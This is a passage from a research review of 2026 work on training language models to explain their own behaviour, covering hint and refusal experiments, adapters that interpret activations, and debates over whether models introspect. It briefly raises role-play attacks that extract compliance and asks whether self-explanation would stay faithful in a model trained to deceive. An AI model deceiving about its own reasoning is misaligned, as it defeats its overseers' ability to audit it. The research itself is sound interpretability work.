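*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines this last problem. Suppose the original model answers A when a hint suggests A, and B without the hint. The training label says that removing the hint would change the answer to B. But learning to explain also changes how the model answers. By the end of training it might answer B in both cases, which would make the label false for the trained model. When asked about the hint, the model can either repeat the label it was trained on or describe its current behavior.

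Their training objective has two parts:

L = average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first part rewards the right explanation e of the original model's behaviour. The second penalises changes in behaviour. Here p₀ and p are the original and current models' probabilities for the answer y to an ordinary question x. If the original gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the current model gives each 0.5, the penalty is

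0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the probabilities are the same, the penalty is zero. The number λ sets its weight, which was 1 in the main experiments.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks. In the first, it had to say how removing a hint would change its answer. In the second, it had to say whether a system prompt framing a story in the first or third person changed its verdict. The stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In the third, it had to say whether its decision to refuse a request depended on the role the system prompt gave the user, such as a teacher.

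The penalty reduced the changes in behaviour but did not prevent them. Where the original and current models behaved differently, the current model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on refusals. Overall, its explanations on hints matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time, although every label had described the original. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations described the original model better than the current one.

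To check whether the current model's behaviour had just become easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain it. The copy was right only 78.5% of the time, less often than the current model itself. This is better evidence of privileged access than the comparison between Qwen and Llama, because the copy started from the same weights and had labels for the behaviour it was explaining.

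They also tested whether the model's answer and its explanation share a mechanism. They copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much each replacement changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, compared with 0.53 without the penalty and 0.20 before any explanation training. This suggests that the explanation came to depend on the same activations as the answer. Some overlap is expected because the question about the hint contains the original question, but this alone doesn't account for the result, since the correlations were lower in the other two models.

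However, the mechanism is still unclear. Those figures are for the answer given with the hint, but the explanation also has to predict the answer given without it. For that second answer, Guo and colleagues found a correlation when they copied activations in one direction but not in the other.

#### Learning new behaviour without new labels

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model could explain behaviour that its explanation training had not covered. They wrote nonsense questions, such as one about "pseudoalloy microphases", and trained the model to give arbitrary answers to them while also training it to explain the effect of hints on ordinary questions. The model then correctly explained the effect of hints on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. A model trained only on the ordinary explanations did no better than chance at predicting the answers to the nonsense questions.

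On new nonsense questions, the accuracy was 79.8%. The model nearly always followed the hint on these questions, so the difficult part was to say which arbitrary answer it would have given without the hint. Nobody had taught it those answers, so it must have worked them out when asked. Simulation again seems the most likely explanation, but it is useful because it predicted the model's behaviour on new questions.

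The model's explanations also changed when more realistic training changed its behaviour. For instance, training on warmer, more empathetic dialogue can make a model more likely to flatter. In all four combinations the researchers tried, the explanations fitted the model's new behaviour better than its old one. This is relevant to the argument that separate explainers go out of date. If the result holds more widely, developers could train a model to explain itself alongside its other training, without making new labels after every change.

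#### When the effect appears

Guo and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how well the labels agree with the model's current behaviour throughout training. To test this, they made new labels at every step and falsified some of them. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the model explained its own behaviour better than the original model's, but when 60% or fewer were correct, it explained both poorly.

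The 70% threshold does not hold in general. In another experiment, all the explanation labels came from Llama, and they matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The two experiments used different learning rates, and at the lower rate, even very noisy labels did little damage.

Two other results count against the hypothesis. A higher learning rate made the model's behaviour drift further from the labels, which should have weakened the effect, but the gap in favour of its current behaviour grew. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights kept the behaviour closer to the original, but the effect appeared only when that set was fairly large. Guo and colleagues report both results as open problems.

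The tasks were also narrow, with one type of cue per model. In the refusal task, the training data contained so few cases where removing the user's claimed role would lead to a refusal that the model never learned to give that answer. It therefore couldn't identify cases where it had complied only because of that role, which are the cases someone investigating role-play attacks would want to find.

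### Keeping the model frozen

Another way to meet the strict objection is not to change the model at all. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, return to the SelfIE idea of inserting an activation into a prompt that asks for its meaning. They leave every weight of the language model alone and train only a small adapter that transforms the activation before it goes in. The simplest useful version is

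f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and the bias b is a fixed list of numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, this adds up to 4,097 trainable numbers. More complex versions add a matrix that can treat different directions differently.

The researchers trained adapters on SAE features and their published labels. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a correct label, so exp(−loss) is the typical probability of each token.

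| Adapter | Loss on new features | Typical probability of a label's next word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.834 | 0.8% |
| α only | 4.543 | 1.1% |
| α and b | 1.787 | 16.7% |
| α, b and a small matrix | 1.619 | 19.8% |
| Full matrix and b | 1.743 | 17.5% |

Adding the bias reduces the loss by 2.756, about 85% of the total improvement of 3.215. But the bias is the same for every activation, so it can't contain information about any particular one. Given an activation of zero, the adapter produces generic descriptions that resemble the training labels. An adapter trained on labels in capital letters wrote accurate descriptions in capitals. Much of the improvement in loss therefore comes from getting the model to write in the expected style, though the bias also seems to put the model in a state where it can use the activation.

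Tests of content show that the adapter does more than fix the style. Using activations from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a topic, untrained SelfIE identified the right topic 1.3% of the time. An adapter with only α and b did so 79.4% of the time, and one with a full matrix 93.7%. (A prompt of this kind names the topic, so a system that recovered the text would also succeed.)

In Llama-3.3-70B, the adapter's descriptions of SAE features were sometimes better than the labels it had learned from. Pepper and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write text that fitted it and checking whether the text activated the feature. It did so 69.7% of the time for the adapter's descriptions, compared with 50.0% for the published labels and 60.4% when paraphrases of those labels were included. For one feature, text written from the published label, "The assistant should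 complete a code snippet", activated the feature 2% of the time. Text written from the adapter's description, which was about event listeners and callback functions, activated it every time, although Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for its effect.

In a more ambitious experiment, the researchers looked for unstated steps in the model's reasoning. Llama completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. For each of 500 such questions, they generated ten descriptions of the activation at every layer and token. At least one description named the unstated step for 91.0% of the questions, compared with 56.4% without the adapter.

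A single mention was enough to count, even if it was the only success in 3,840 attempts for a 12-token prompt in a 32-layer model. The frozen model could also name the author of *The Republic*, because the researchers had kept only questions where it could. If the activation contained only the title, the model could have added "Plato" while describing it, just as a verbalizer can add Pakistan to the name Mohammad Aziz. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Llama used Plato as an intermediate step in reaching Athens. Showing that would require replacing the suspected Plato activation with one for another author and checking whether the city changed.

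On topics and SAE features, the frozen model with an adapter did about as well as a fine-tuned copy. This makes the strict objection less pressing, because researchers can keep the interpreter identical to the target with little loss in performance. But these results don't establish privileged access, since they don't compare the model with a different one. Pepper and colleagues treat privileged access as an open possibility.

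### Does accurate self-description amount to introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to use the word "introspection". In their view, a test of introspection in the strong sense has to meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that the answer can't be worked out from the input alone. It must also require the model to represent something about its own representations, such as "my usual state has been altered", rather than just react to that state.

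They re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups by a language model's activations along some direction. The model saw examples with their group labels and had to classify new sentences. Since the labels came from its own activations, its success seemed to show that it could monitor them.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the representations of the words before any layer of the model had processed them, and these did at least as well as the model. In another version, they shuffled the labels used to choose the direction. This still gave a well-defined measurement of the model's activations, but one no longer linked to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always picking the more common group. The model therefore needed only the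 text to succeed in the original version.

A second target was an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on conflicts between what a model learned in training and a statement in its prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of France". The model had to predict which of the two was stronger in its activations. On one measure, Gemma 3-27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier given only word pairs such as "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time.

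A different kind of experiment, by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic (2025), avoids this problem. Lindsey added a vector for a concept to the activations of Claude models, which could sometimes detect the change. Nothing in the text revealed it, so the models must have used their internal states. However, a model may detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any interference in its activations. Four open models often reported interference there too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not test the Claude models, so it is unknown whether they are better at this.

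Other evidence suggests that models do have an advantage in describing themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark intended to separate real self-knowledge from inference that an outsider could make. It concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the way they choose outputs, though success on one task did not reliably carry over to others. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models then reported those weights accurately, though a reader couldn't have guessed them from the question. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

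The two sides disagree less than readers might expect from the papers' titles. The positive results are mostly about how a model behaves, and simulation or stored knowledge could produce them. Singh and colleagues accept that a model can have an advantage over other models in describing its own behavior, but deny that this shows the model is inspecting its own hidden states.

Their second condition may not matter much to an auditor. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Like a probe used as a monitor, such a rule can be useful without any concept of itself. But a rule that responds to any strange prompt can't show that someone has tampered with the model.

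### The training labels have limits of their own

Training a model to explain itself requires correct explanations, and these came from the tools whose weaknesses made self-explanation attractive. An explainer trained on SAE labels learns to imitate them. Belinda Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible score and attributed about 43% of the failures to poor published labels and only about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer.

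Some of these errors disappear in training. If the labels for similar features contain unrelated mistakes, the explainer can learn what the labels have in common and become more accurate than many of them. This is probably how the adapter outperformed its training data. But the explainer can't average out a mistake that most labels share. If the labelling method tends to produce single words rather than broader meanings, the explainer will learn to do the same.

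Labels made by removing part of the input are more reliable, because they come from running the model again and observing what happens. But each label covers only the removal that was tested. If a prompt contains two hints that point to B and either is enough to produce that answer, removing one at a time never changes the answer, as with the bank's OR model. An explainer trained on these results could therefore lead readers to think that neither hint had any influence.

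Patching has this weakness too. Like steering, it can put the target in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so an explainer may predict the result perfectly and still reveal little about how the target processes ordinary text.

The test scores depend on the same tools, so 83.4% measures agreement with the results of removing a hint, not accuracy about the model's reasoning in general. Self-explanation would be most valuable for questions that no tool can answer, but nobody can produce labels or check the answers for those questions. Using it there means trusting that honesty about hints carries over to, for example, a hidden motive. Guo and colleagues found that explanations extended to new behaviour, but always for the same kind of question about the same kind of cue. They leave open whether faithful self-explanation would survive in a model that had learned to deceive. Like Belinda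 Li's group, they recommend using self-explanation alongside tools that examine the model from outside.
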